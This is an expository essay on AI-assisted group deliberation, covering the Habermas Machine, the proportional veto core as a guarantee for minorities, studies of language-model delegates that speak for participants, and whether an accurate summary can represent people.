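The 2024 experiments used groups of at most five people. They included a virtual citizens' assembly of 200, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, but they did not test a single statement for all 200 people together. One dissenter in a group of five is 20 per cent, so the experiments contain no minority as small as the town's night workers, who make up five per cent of the residents.

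Even if the machine kept giving minorities their proportional weight, this would make little difference to such a small group. A weight of 0.05 moves a statement one twentieth of the way from the majority's position to the minority's, which a reader would hardly notice. The night workers need a clause about deliveries, and the measure would not show whether the statement includes one.

The machine would also have to consider a thousand critiques in the second round, most of them from people it can only partly satisfy. In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues proposed working in stages for groups of this size, starting with tables of ten.

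They do not specify who would vote in the later stages. If each stage follows its majority, a position could prevail with the support of six residents at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of 1,000 people. Random seating makes such an extreme case very unlikely, but seating people by neighbourhood could bring a real deliberation closer to it.

They also propose letting participants see the rankings the reward model predicts for them and correct its mistakes. When a prediction is uncertain, the participant could answer a clarifying question, or the election could take account of a range of possible rankings instead of one guess. The candidate statements should reflect the spread of opinion in the group, but the 2024 machine did nothing to ensure this except remove exact duplicates. For large groups, a second model could criticise the statements to help people find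 flaws.

The questions and data from the 2024 experiments are public, but no independent team seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with human mediators. Nor does anyone seem to have published a trial in which a thousand people produced one statement this way. Habermolt had collected 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations by May 2026, but its delegates rank the statements, so its results cannot show whether the people they represent would endorse the winners. Chooi and colleagues used simulated voters to test several ways of choosing a group statement, including the Schulze method.

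## Protecting a minority from a statement it rejects

A group statement can win a vote and still be the text that a large minority likes least. Suppose the town's 100 residents choose between three drafts:

- A: "Close the street, with no exceptions."
- B: "Close the street for a trial year, with exemptions."
- C: "The council should look into the matter."

Suppose 60 residents rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Draft A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses. The council could then present A as the town's common ground, although 40 residents rank it last and everyone ranks B first or second.

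Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, use rankings like these to show that the right choice depends on the purpose. If the 100 people are electing a president, A makes sense because 60 per cent of the public would constantly challenge B's initiatives. B makes sense for choosing a meeting time or settling an armed dispute, because an outcome that 40 per cent cannot accept defeats the purpose. A text that claims to be common ground is closer to the second case.

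Other voting rules would also choose A. Many satisfy the mutual majority criterion, which requires that if more than half of the voters rank the same candidates above all others, one of those candidates wins. Under these rules, a minority cannot stop a statement that everyone else ranks first. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2018) starts from this criterion to measure how far a majority can dictate the result.

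The Habermas Machine's statements gave weight to minorities on average, but that doesn't guarantee protection for a minority, because a guarantee has to hold for every possible set of rankings. When residents rank the drafts as above, the Schulze method still chooses A.

### The proportional veto core

Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, proposed a rule that does give minorities a guarantee. Each group may reject a share of the candidates roughly equal to its share of the voters, provided its members agree on which ones. A group T blocks a candidate if there is a set S of other candidates that every member of T prefers to it, and

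size of S / number of candidates > 1 − |T|/n,

where |T| is the number of people in the group and n is the number of voters. The proportional veto core consists of the candidates that no group blocks.

In the example, the 40 residents all prefer B and C to A. Those are two thirds of the drafts, which is more than the required 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the 40 block A. The 60 supporters prefer only A to B. That is one third of the drafts, which is less than the 0.4 they need, so they cannot block B. All 100 residents prefer B to C, which is enough for the whole town to block C, so only B is left.

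Moulin proved that a finite list always has at least one candidate that no group vetoes. Ianovski and Kondratev add that no rule that treats voters equally and always leaves a candidate could give groups larger vetoes.

When the list is short, though, the veto may not protect a lone dissenter. The Habermas Machine's participants usually rank four statements in groups of five. One member is 20 per cent of the group, so to block a statement she would have to prefer more than 80 per cent of the statements to it. Even if she ranks it last, she prefers only three of the four, or 75 per cent. In the machine's simulated election, which has 16 drafts, one member could block up to three. The veto would protect her more at that stage, but only if the machine predicted her ranking correctly.

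### The critical ε as a score for common ground

A language model can always write another draft, so nobody can count all the candidates. Chooi and colleagues replace the share of candidates with a probability. They assume that drafts come from a fixed source, such as a model with a particular prompt, and measure a set of statements by the chance that a new draft belongs to it. A group T then blocks a statement if all its members prefer to it a set S with

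P(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The margin ε makes blocking harder. Without it, every statement may be blocked, because the whole town could like another one slightly better. With a positive margin, the unblocked statements always have a combined probability of at least ε.

Suppose the ten residents who want access for disabled drivers all prefer the same 95 per cent of drafts to "Close the street with no exceptions." Because they are 10 per cent of the town, they block the statement if that share of drafts is greater than 0.90 + ε, which is true for every ε below 0.05.

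The critical ε of a statement is the smallest margin at which no group blocks it, and the best score is 0. This statement has a critical ε of 0.05 if no other group objects more strongly. Chooi and colleagues interpret the score as the share of voters one would have to ignore in each group to keep any group from blocking the statement, which here means five of the ten residents.

Groups can also combine their objections. If the five night workers join the ten, and all 15 prefer the same 93 per cent of drafts, the critical ε rises to 0.93 − 0.85 = 0.08.

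The score is less sensitive to small groups, because no group can raise it above its own share of the population. Even if the night workers dislike a statement more than any other, they alone cannot raise its critical ε above 0.05. In a country of 50 million people, a statement could score 0.01 even if 500,000 people consider it the worst of all.

A veto also doesn't add anyone's request to the text. The town's group statement, "We want cleaner air on the high street, and any change should protect access and trade", leaves out late deliveries, but the night workers probably prefer it to drafts that ban all vehicles at all hours. Unless it is among the worst five per cent of drafts for them, they cannot block it on their own.

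### When similar drafts count as one

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it resists vote-splitting, a property known as independence of clones. Chooi and colleagues object that this property can hurt a minority. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. The Schulze method in effect treats the 99 as a single candidate, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. The proportional veto core counts each neutral statement separately, so any two of 100 voters can block the insult if they both prefer the neutral statements.

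The property also applies only when every voter ranks the similar drafts next to one another. A language model tends to produce paraphrases rather than exact copies, and if even one voter ranks a dissimilar draft between two paraphrases, adding paraphrases may change the winner.

### Finding a statement by elimination

To find a statement in the core, Chooi and colleagues propose a simple procedure:

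1. A model writes a list of drafts.
2. The organiser picks a participant at random, asks which remaining draft they like least and deletes it.
3. The organiser repeats the second step until one draft is left.

To see why this protects minorities, suppose there are 101 drafts and each of the 100 residents gets one turn to delete a draft. Ten residents all prefer the same 95 drafts to A, which leaves five others besides A. None of the ten will delete any of the 95 while A is on the list, because they like A less. Even if five of the ten residents use their turns to delete the five other drafts, the next of the ten will delete A.

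In practice, the drafts and participants are random samples, which may not match the whole population. To keep the error within ε, the procedure needs numbers of drafts and questions that each grow as 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving ε therefore requires roughly four times as many of each. Neither number depends on the size of the population.

Chooi and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better in the worst case. Suppose there are only two drafts, and slightly more than half of the voters prefer one of them. Finding out which draft the majority prefers is like finding out whether a coin lands heads 51 or 49 per cent of the time. The number of tosses needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two percentages.

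Producing a good statement takes fewer drafts than identifying one. For ε = 0.05, a list of 60 drafts has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing a statement in the core. For a list of 16, as in the Habermas Machine's simulated election, the guaranteed chance is only 56 per cent. Identifying such a statement with 95 per cent certainty requires about 48,000 drafts and as many questions under the published formula, and the first participant would have to find the worst of all 48,000 drafts.

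No council could ask that of its residents. A model could predict their answers, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of those predictions. The formula covers the worst case, however, and much smaller samples may be enough in practice.

### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested this on six political topics with 815 fictional adults, whose profiles reflect the US census. In each of ten repetitions per topic, GPT-5 mini wrote a statement for each of 100 profiles and ranked all 100 statements on behalf of each profile. Each method then received random samples of 20 profiles and 20 statements, and the researchers scored its choice against all 100 profiles and statements.

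The table shows the average critical ε for two of the topics. Veto by consumption, a method by Ianovski and Kondratev, always chooses from the core of the sample it receives. In this method, all voters use up their least favourite remaining candidate at the same speed. The Borda rule gives points for each position in a ranking, and plurality counts only first choices. The last two columns show a separate test with only conservative voters.

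| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Abortion, conservatives | Healthcare, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Borda | 0.008 | 0.001 | not given | not given |
| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.003 | not given | not given |
| Plurality | 0.087 | 0.016 | not given | not given |
| Model that sees only the topic | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.278 | 0.005 |
| Model that sees the 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.018 |
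| Model that sees the voters' profiles | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.107 | 0.005 |
| Random statement | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.136 | 0.042 |

Veto by consumption was designed to find the core, so its low scores are unsurprising. The finding that samples of 20 were enough is more useful. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics.

The Schulze method's critical ε was low on average but high in some runs. In the worst of its 40 runs on abortion, it was at least 0.14, which requires an objecting group of at least 14 of the 100 voters. Borda's worst result was about as bad, while veto by consumption's worst was 0.02.

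Chooi and colleagues write that statements composed by a model scored better than the Schulze method's choices. Their figures clearly support this on only one of the six topics, abortion. On four of the others, the Schulze method did better than every version of the model.

The model did much worse when the common ground it proposed did not suit the voters. On abortion, the average score of the model that saw only the topic rose from 0.010 with the general population to 0.019 with progressives and 0.278 with conservatives. Giving the model the conservative voters' profiles reduced the score to 0.107, still about 80 times that of veto by consumption. Chooi and colleagues had expected such a problem because developers train models to suit the general population. On healthcare, however, the model that saw only the topic did no worse with conservatives.

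No person ranked any of these statements, so the results depend on how GPT-5 mini simulates people. When the researchers had it score the statements, the rankings were often nearly the reverse of the order in which it received them. They avoided this by having it repeatedly pick the ten most preferred and ten least preferred statements. They also instructed each fictional person to seek common ground, so the lists probably contained fewer blunt opinions than a real consultation would.

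Chooi and colleagues also compared the voting rules on real rankings, including those from the Habermas Machine's participants. The standard rules came out in the same order, with Borda best and plurality worst. This makes the comparison between rules more credible, but they did not check the model-written statements or the test with conservative voters in this way.

### A statement that nobody blocks or approves

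The veto core can favour bland text too, because a text can survive every veto without having any supporters. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four candidates. In the town, the voters could be three equal groups, and the candidates could be three concrete plans and a vague statement that nobody approves. Each group approves two of the plans and ranks the vague statement third and the remaining plan last. If each group rejects a different plan, the groups block all three, and only the vague statement is left.

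*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also asking voters which options they find acceptable. Only people who find an option unacceptable can help to block it, and they have less power the more voters approve of it. If the other 90 residents approve of "Close the street with no exceptions", the ten who object count as 10/90, or about 11 per cent. If only 60 approve and 40 object, the objectors count as 40/60, or about 67 per cent. Every option that is not blocked has the approval of at least half of the voters, but sometimes every option is blocked.

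Dong and colleagues tested their rule on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, accepting every answer with majority approval let through at least one that a minority was entitled to block. In 52 cases, a version of the veto core without the approval weights let through an answer that fewer than half approved. The new rule avoided both problems, as its design guarantees.

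### Who chooses the source of the drafts

The guarantee's main weakness is that it depends on the mix of drafts the model produces. In the example with drafts A, B and C, each draft counted for one third, and B was the only survivor. Suppose instead that the model writes something like A 55 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 5 per cent. The 40 residents now prefer only 45 per cent of the drafts to A, which is less than the 60 per cent they need. The 60 supporters prefer 55 per cent of the drafts to B, which is more than the 40 per cent they need. A becomes the only survivor, although no resident has changed their ranking.

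An organiser could also weaken a group's veto by adding drafts that the group likes less than the statement it wants to block. The ten residents who wanted disabled access could block "Close the street with no exceptions" because they preferred 95 per cent of drafts to it. If the organiser changes the prompt so that a tenth of all drafts propose something worse, such as banning disabled drivers from the whole town centre, that share falls to 85.5 per cent. They need more than 90 per cent, so they lose their veto.

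Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the drafts. They suggest using a model trained to be neutral, or a base model, which lacks the later training that seems to make models less politically moderate. Another option is to give more weight to statements that people value more, but this can let the majority decide again. If a clear majority ranks a statement first and that statement accounts for more than half of the total value people place on all statements, it is the only one left in the core.

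In the experiments, the model wrote each draft from the perspective of a randomly drawn voter. This gives each group a share of the drafts in proportion to its size, but it does not protect a small group from a demand that appears in many drafts. If 20 per cent of the town's drafts call for a closure without exceptions, the ten residents can block at most half of those drafts, the ones they like least.

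## A model that speaks in a participant's place

Chooi and colleagues had a model rank statements on behalf of fictional adults, so a wrong ranking misrepresented nobody. A delegate writes, ranks or votes for a real participant, and it may have to do three different things for her:

- Predict her choice: would the night worker vote for a plan that bans late deliveries?
- Write what she would say: which reasons would she give?
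- Change position as she would: what would she accept after hearing the others?

Suppose a resident explains in her reply to the council that she works nights and needs deliveries after ten. A model can easily predict that she would vote against a ban on late deliveries, and it can write a convincing paragraph about her shifts. Then a disabled driver tells the meeting that late vans block the only ramp. The night worker might insist on her request, or she might agree to collect her parcels from a side street. Her reply doesn't indicate which she would choose, because she hadn't thought about the ramp when she wrote it.

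A model can score well at predicting participants' choices without predicting any of their changes of mind. If 100 residents vote before and after a discussion and 15 of them switch sides, a model that repeats everyone's first vote gets 85 of the final votes right. But it misses all 15 changes, which distinguish a deliberation from a poll.

### Predicting a choice

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In the data, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models, all now several generations old, on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half. The best model predicted 77 per cent of the choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 21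 of 24 comparisons, the models were also more accurate than assuming that left-wing volunteers always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's.

But in this test the models received only each volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Two liberal 26-year-old men with master's degrees living in Rio de Janeiro would get identical predictions, even if their opinions differed. The models were also less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, and swapping the order of two proposals sometimes changed the prediction.

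The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the 267 volunteers explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity among all of them. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 per cent. Gudiño and colleagues still concluded that the models of the time were not ready to act for citizens.

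Interviews give a model more information about each person. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models given interviews with 1,000 people reproduced their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In *Agora* (2026), Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 interviews with 90 US residents. The model predicted their views on a $30 minimum wage and on preferring domestic job applicants with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. The interviewer had asked about both topics, so the test partly measures reading comprehension.

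Even 82 per cent accuracy would be too low to find a small minority. Suppose a model predicts whether each of the town's 100 residents needs late deliveries, and it is right 82 per cent of the time both for those who do and for those who don't. It would correctly list about four of the five night workers, but it would also list about 17 of the other 95 residents. About four in five people on the list would therefore not need late deliveries.

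### Writing an opinion or a critique

Writing is harder to score than voting, because the same opinion can take many forms. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging a delegate by its effect on the group's decision. In simplified form,

error = |expected value of the outcome with the person − expected value of the outcome with the delegate|,

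where the value is what the outcome is worth to the participants. If there are several possible decision procedures, the largest error counts. A delegate can therefore use different words from its user as long as the group ends up with an equally good result.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this on Habermas Machine deliberations involving 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Their delegates wrote only the critique of the first group statement, guided by the participant's opinion. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but warned that the rich would leave if it were too severe. The larger of two trained models produced a critique making the same point, while the smaller one produced only an expression of agreement with the statement.

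The researchers then replaced one or all of a group's critiques with the trained models' versions and had the machine revise its statement. A model that predicts participants' agreement gave these statements about the same scores as the originals. No participant rated them, and Jarrett and colleagues write that only human endorsement can firmly establish whether a delegate is faithful. They built the delegates to test decision procedures in simulation and do not propose them as substitutes for people.

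By this definition, a delegate can represent someone in a minority while omitting her opinion, if the procedure would have ignored that opinion anyway. If a procedure ignores the night worker, for example, a delegate that never mentions deliveries counts as representing her perfectly, because the outcome is the same as if she had taken part. When the researchers replaced a single critique, a judge model found fairly little difference in the result even if the delegate was poor, probably because the machine tends to disregard unusual critiques.

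Delegates on the Habermolt website do more on their users' behalf. Each one first interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join deliberations by itself on a regular schedule, or the user can send it to a particular deliberation after an interview on that topic.

Low and colleagues found that delegates' opinions in the same deliberation were more alike when the delegates worked from their notes alone than after interviews on the topic. The opinions' average similarity in meaning was 0.745 with notes alone and 0.649 after interviews, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

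This is probably because a model fills gaps in its notes with its own default views. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may already have more distinctive views.

Users can edit or withdraw an opinion, or ask the delegate to rewrite it. A weekly email shows them the action that a judge model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own delegates, only eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their opinions, or may never have looked at them. Correcting the delegate's notes affects only the opinions it writes later, so users have to find and fix similar mistakes in past deliberations one by one.

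The less information a model has about a person, the more it has to rely on the groups she belongs to. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups and found that the models misportrayed these groups and made their members seem more alike than they are. A delegate told only that its user is a disabled driver may argue for access but overlook that she also owns a shop on the high street.

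Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, measured how strong this effect can be. They gave GPT-6 Sol detailed fictional profiles of 640 Koreans and asked it to answer real survey questions as each of them. When two profiles had the same sex, age group, education and region, the model gave the same first and second choices for both 46 to 47 per cent of the time. Two real respondents matched in this way gave the same choices 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

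### Changing position after hearing others

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested the third task one person at a time. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on three topics, including universal basic income. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models received each person's first answer, the same comments and a personal profile, and predicted the second answer.

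Five of the six models showed no clear lean in either direction, but this is little evidence of how accurately they predicted individuals' answers. GPT-5 mini's errors averaged only 0.01 points on a five-point scale because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but its prediction for a single answer was off by 0.82 points on average. All the models changed position more often than people did, and in smaller steps. They also could not identify which comments a person had found convincing, since the correlation between their rankings and the person's own was close to zero.

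The models needed each person's first answer. When they had to predict it from demographic details and personality traits, all six made systematic errors in the second answer too. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* used similar profiles of 341 people and found that the models were more easily swayed by other people's opinions than the people were.

Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberation in which a South Korean panel discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panellists who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 per cent after three days of discussion. The researchers built 498 simulated panellists from the survey records of real respondents and ran them on six models. Initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. After three rounds of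 debate, all six simulated panels had a majority for stopping construction.

These simulated panellists were given only five facts about a person, such as her age and party, and their debate was much thinner than the real one. A delegate based on a good interview might do better, but it might still share a more basic problem that Jang and colleagues found when they simulated discussions of other Korean policies. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the simulated citizens changed sides over three rounds. Yet in five of the six models, the groups' average final opinions were nearly the same whether or not members could see one another's contributions.

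A one-line reminder of the starting position sharply reduced these changes, but it may also stop a delegate from responding to what others say. The night worker's delegate may then keep requesting late deliveries whatever the disabled driver says. If the designer leaves the reminder out, the delegate may drop her request for reasons unrelated to the blocked ramp, so neither version shows what she would have done.

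### When delegates deliberate with one another

If every resident sent a delegate, these errors could make the residents appear to agree more than they do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with groups of models. In the puzzle, people see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." Each model started from the answer one human participant had given before the discussion.

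About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the models almost always did, so the fairest comparison is with the 45 groups in which every person posted. Of these, 51 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the model groups, or 96 per cent when the same model used its reasoning mode.

Shao also replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words so that the models could not recall the well-known solution. With this change, 74 per cent of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

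Results from a puzzle with a correct solution may not apply to a dispute about a high street. In a small trial on the ethics of using AI in hiring, with 20 people in five groups, Shao found that the models made the opposite error and changed their opinions less readily than the people had. *DEBATE* (2025) was a broader test, with 697 human groups and 107 topics, and groups of models again converged more than groups of people. Further training on human discussions reduced the excess convergence, but the models still changed their opinions differently from people.

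Full agreement is not the goal of deliberation anyway. People can leave a discussion with a better understanding of why they disagree, and the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science, tries to capture this. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "The shops depend on passing cars", and rank the policy options. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how strongly their ratings correlate, r(C), and how strongly their rankings correlate, r(P). Then

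index = 1 − 2 × average over all pairs of |r(C) − r(P)|.

Suppose a shopkeeper and a clean-air campaigner give fairly similar ratings, with a correlation of 0.4, but their rankings of the options have a correlation of −0.1. The index for this pair is 0. During the discussion they discover that they disagree about how much trade depends on cars, and the correlation of their ratings falls to 0.1. Neither has changed their ranking, but the index rises to 0.6 because their level of agreement about the reasons is now closer to their level of agreement about what to do.

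*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) applied the index to groups of five models that discussed the topics of 12 real citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored about as high as human ones on an automatic measure of respect, justification and engagement. But even when the models were given detailed instructions on how to deliberate well, the index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. Both figures are uncertain, and their margins of error overlap.

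The difference in diversity is much clearer, as the model groups began with about a third of the variety of views found in the assemblies. The index alone would not show this, since five identical copies of a model would score a perfect 1 without discussing anything. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models contrasting viewpoints drawn from real survey answers. This raised the variety above the human level but did not improve the index.

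Flechtner adds that high rankings for the Habermas Machine's statements cannot show whether participants understood one another's reasons or merely found the wording acceptable. This is a fair objection to treating approval as proof of good deliberation, but it does not show that the machine's human participants failed to deliberate. Neither do Flechtner's results, which come from groups made up entirely of models. Measuring the index before and after a session with the machine would help settle the question.

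### Passing on a junior member's message

A model can also speak for someone who is present but afraid to disagree. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested this with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. Each group had three members in senior roles and one in a junior role, and made two business decisions. Some groups had no AI. In others, a model posted its own counterarguments to the emerging majority view. In the rest, the model did the same, but the junior member could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

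Relaying the messages increased participation, but it significantly reduced the junior members' satisfaction and their sense that it was safe to speak. The seniors discounted what they took to be a machine's opinion, so the juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments and could not claim them as their own. Counterarguments alone worked better, making junior members more satisfied and less marginalised, apparently because theirs was no longer the only dissent.

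Neither method gave the juniors much power, since 80 per cent of the decisions across all conditions followed the seniors' preferences. The study is small, with about eight junior members per condition if the groups were evenly divided. It still shows a problem that better predictions would not solve, because even a delegate that expresses the night worker's request perfectly may get less attention for it than she would.

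### Would absent people be better off with a delegate?

The case for delegates is that they could represent people who would otherwise have no say, such as a night worker who is asleep when the council meets or a resident who lacks the confidence to speak in public. Low and colleagues argue that delegates could extend participation to people without the time or access to take part directly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a theoretical study of budget votes in which delegates that had learned absent voters' behaviour produced results consistent with full turnout. However, the review also covers a separate experiment in which most participants said they would rather play than delegate.

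The largest trial with people had similarly mixed results. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 Americans each tried three ways of helping to divide a budget between AI safety priorities, on different topics. They joined a discussion with four AI agents playing fictional people, sent an AI delegate to such a discussion after an interview, and gave an interview to a single model that wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model.

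Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. This share depends on the measure of satisfaction. The table shows the advantage of each process over the single model, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Delegate | Taking part directly | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
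| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Participants generally agreed that their delegate had represented their opinions accurately, but how accurate they found it explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between sending a delegate and taking part. One wrote that the delegate had been "steamrolled". People changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when a delegate took part for them, slightly less than the 15.4 when they took part themselves. The trial did not test whether the delegates gave way where their users would have. It also did not include a discussion among several people, so nobody had to deal with a neighbour who ignored what the delegate wrote.

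Delegates may also bring new inequalities. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that a delegate pulled the final budget closer to its user's wishes if she told it to write at length or to be less cooperative. The underlying model also mattered. Claude Opus 5 gained more influence than four competitors, and Mistral Large gained less. A resident who knows how to instruct a delegate, or can pay for a better one, could get more of what she wants.

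Enríquez and colleagues point to a similar problem in liquid democracy, where citizens can hand their votes to people they trust. Citizens struggle to judge potential delegates, and influence becomes concentrated in a few of them. Giving every citizen her own AI delegate would avoid this, but if thousands of those delegates run on the same model, its default views could gain a similar influence.

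A delegate may be worth these risks if the night worker would otherwise say nothing. Even a rough account of her opinion may then help, provided the council knows a model wrote it. But an accurate delegate needs her starting position and preferably an interview on the topic. If she has time for that, she also has time to send the council a short reply, which a summary can report in her own terms. Enríquez and colleagues prefer this kind of use, in which AI helps citizens express their views instead of speaking for them. It would also suit the resident who lacks confidence.

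The main advantage of a delegate over a written reply is that it can respond when others raise something new, but models have done worst at this task. When the disabled driver mentions the ramp, a delegate could message the night worker to ask whether a side street would do, instead of answering for her. She could reply after her shift.

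## Consent and correction: whether accurate content is enough to represent someone

A delegate that asks the night worker about the side street before it answers gives her control over what the meeting hears in her name. Most summaries give participants no such control, even when they are right about everybody. Suppose the council receives this one: "Sixty want cleaner air; 25 fear lost trade; ten need disabled access; five need late deliveries." It covers all four groups, and its numbers are correct. A critic could still argue that it doesn't represent the residents:

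1. To represent people in a deliberation is to speak with their authorisation and to answer to them.
2. A model's summary has no authorisation from the participants and cannot answer to them.
3. Therefore even an accurate summary does not represent them.

The first premise of this argument comes from political theory, and most of the second comes from philosophers who study language models in democracy. No single critic puts the argument in quite this form.

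### Four views of representation

Political theorists usually start from Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which defines representing as making present again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation*, Pitkin found four views of representation in the way people use the word. Each view leads to a different judgment of the council's summary.

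| View | What it looks for | The accurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | Authorisation, and a way to hold the representative to account | Fails, unless the council arranges for both |
| Descriptive | Resemblance to the people represented | Passes, as far as their opinions go |
| Symbolic | Acceptance by the people represented | Depends on how residents react to it |
| Substantive | Action in the interest of the people represented | Depends on what the council does with it |

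Only the formalistic view supports the premise that representing people requires authorisation. That view sets no standard for how well a representative does the job, so an elected councillor who misreported every voter's opinion would still count as their representative. Representativeness, as Zhu and colleagues measure it, is closest to the descriptive view. An accurate summary can therefore represent the night workers in the descriptive sense but not the formalistic one. Pitkin suggests that people can settle some such disputes by saying which sense they mean.

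Clarifying the word doesn't settle what the council may do with the text. Suppose the shopkeepers propose a one-year trial closure, and an official who has read the summary replies that the supporters would accept it. The summary may describe the 60 supporters perfectly, but none of them offered this concession. Authorisation matters most when someone bargains or makes promises for other people, and an accurate description of their opinions can't replace it.

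### Representatives whom nobody chose

Some theorists deny that a representative needs authorisation. Rehfeld holds that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin, 2022) develops a similar idea for people who speak for others without being elected or appointed.

One example is a speech that Booker T. Washington gave in Atlanta in 1895. The governor of Georgia introduced him as a representative of Black Americans. Washington then promised white Southerners that Black Americans would be patient, and he called agitation for social equality folly. No election had authorized him to make that promise, but the audience treated him as a spokesman, and Salkin argues that this made him one. A night worker could likewise become her colleagues' representative when a news crew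 stops her in the street and asks what they want.

This is a good reply to the premise, but it gives a council little reason to rely on a summary, because acceptance by an audience doesn't require accuracy either. If councillors accepted "Most residents support closing the street" as the town's view, the 15 people whose requests it omits would be worse off than if nobody had claimed to speak for them.

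Salkin responds to this danger by arguing that informal representatives have duties about how they treat the people they speak for and about how well they advance those people's aims. When the two conflict, the duties about treatment normally come first. Salkin's paper is about people and organisations who speak for oppressed or marginalised groups. If its reasoning also applies to summaries, the duties fall on the officials who present a summary as what residents want, since a text cannot have duties.

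### Who answers for the text

According to the political theorist Jane Mansbridge, accountability can mean that people are able to punish a representative, for instance by voting them out, or that the representative has to explain what they did and why. Residents cannot punish a model in any useful sense, but they can ask it for an explanation.

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call it "highly precarious" to have a model justify a collective text by tracing it back to what individuals wrote, because models invent things and adapt their answers to how they are asked. A model can produce plausible reasons for almost any text. They also argue that only someone who can be at fault, and whose positions are stable enough for others to predict, can answer for a decision.

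Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, hold models to a higher standard than human summarisers because one model could summarise every government consultation and bring the same bias to each. Human summarisers are biased too, but each can read only so much, so their different biases tend to cancel out over many consultations.

Yet Lazar and Manuali reject the argument's conclusion. They assess uses of language models against six democratic values, including equality, authorisation and giving the losing side a reason to accept the result. Accurate summaries are compatible with all six, and may even strengthen authorisation and accountability by making it easier for more people to take part. But accuracy is a demanding condition. They cite a 2023 analysis of public comments to a US agency in which models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways, though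 later models may do better.

Defenders of summaries can also reply that a summary is a report, not a representative. A clerk who takes the minutes of a council meeting doesn't ask each speaker to approve the wording, and nobody thinks the clerk speaks for them. At the European Commission's citizens' panels, facilitators take and sort notes on what people say, and the organisers' staff combine the groups' proposals into the list that everyone votes on. If representing people required their individual consent to every sentence, most texts by human rapporteurs would also fail to represent them.

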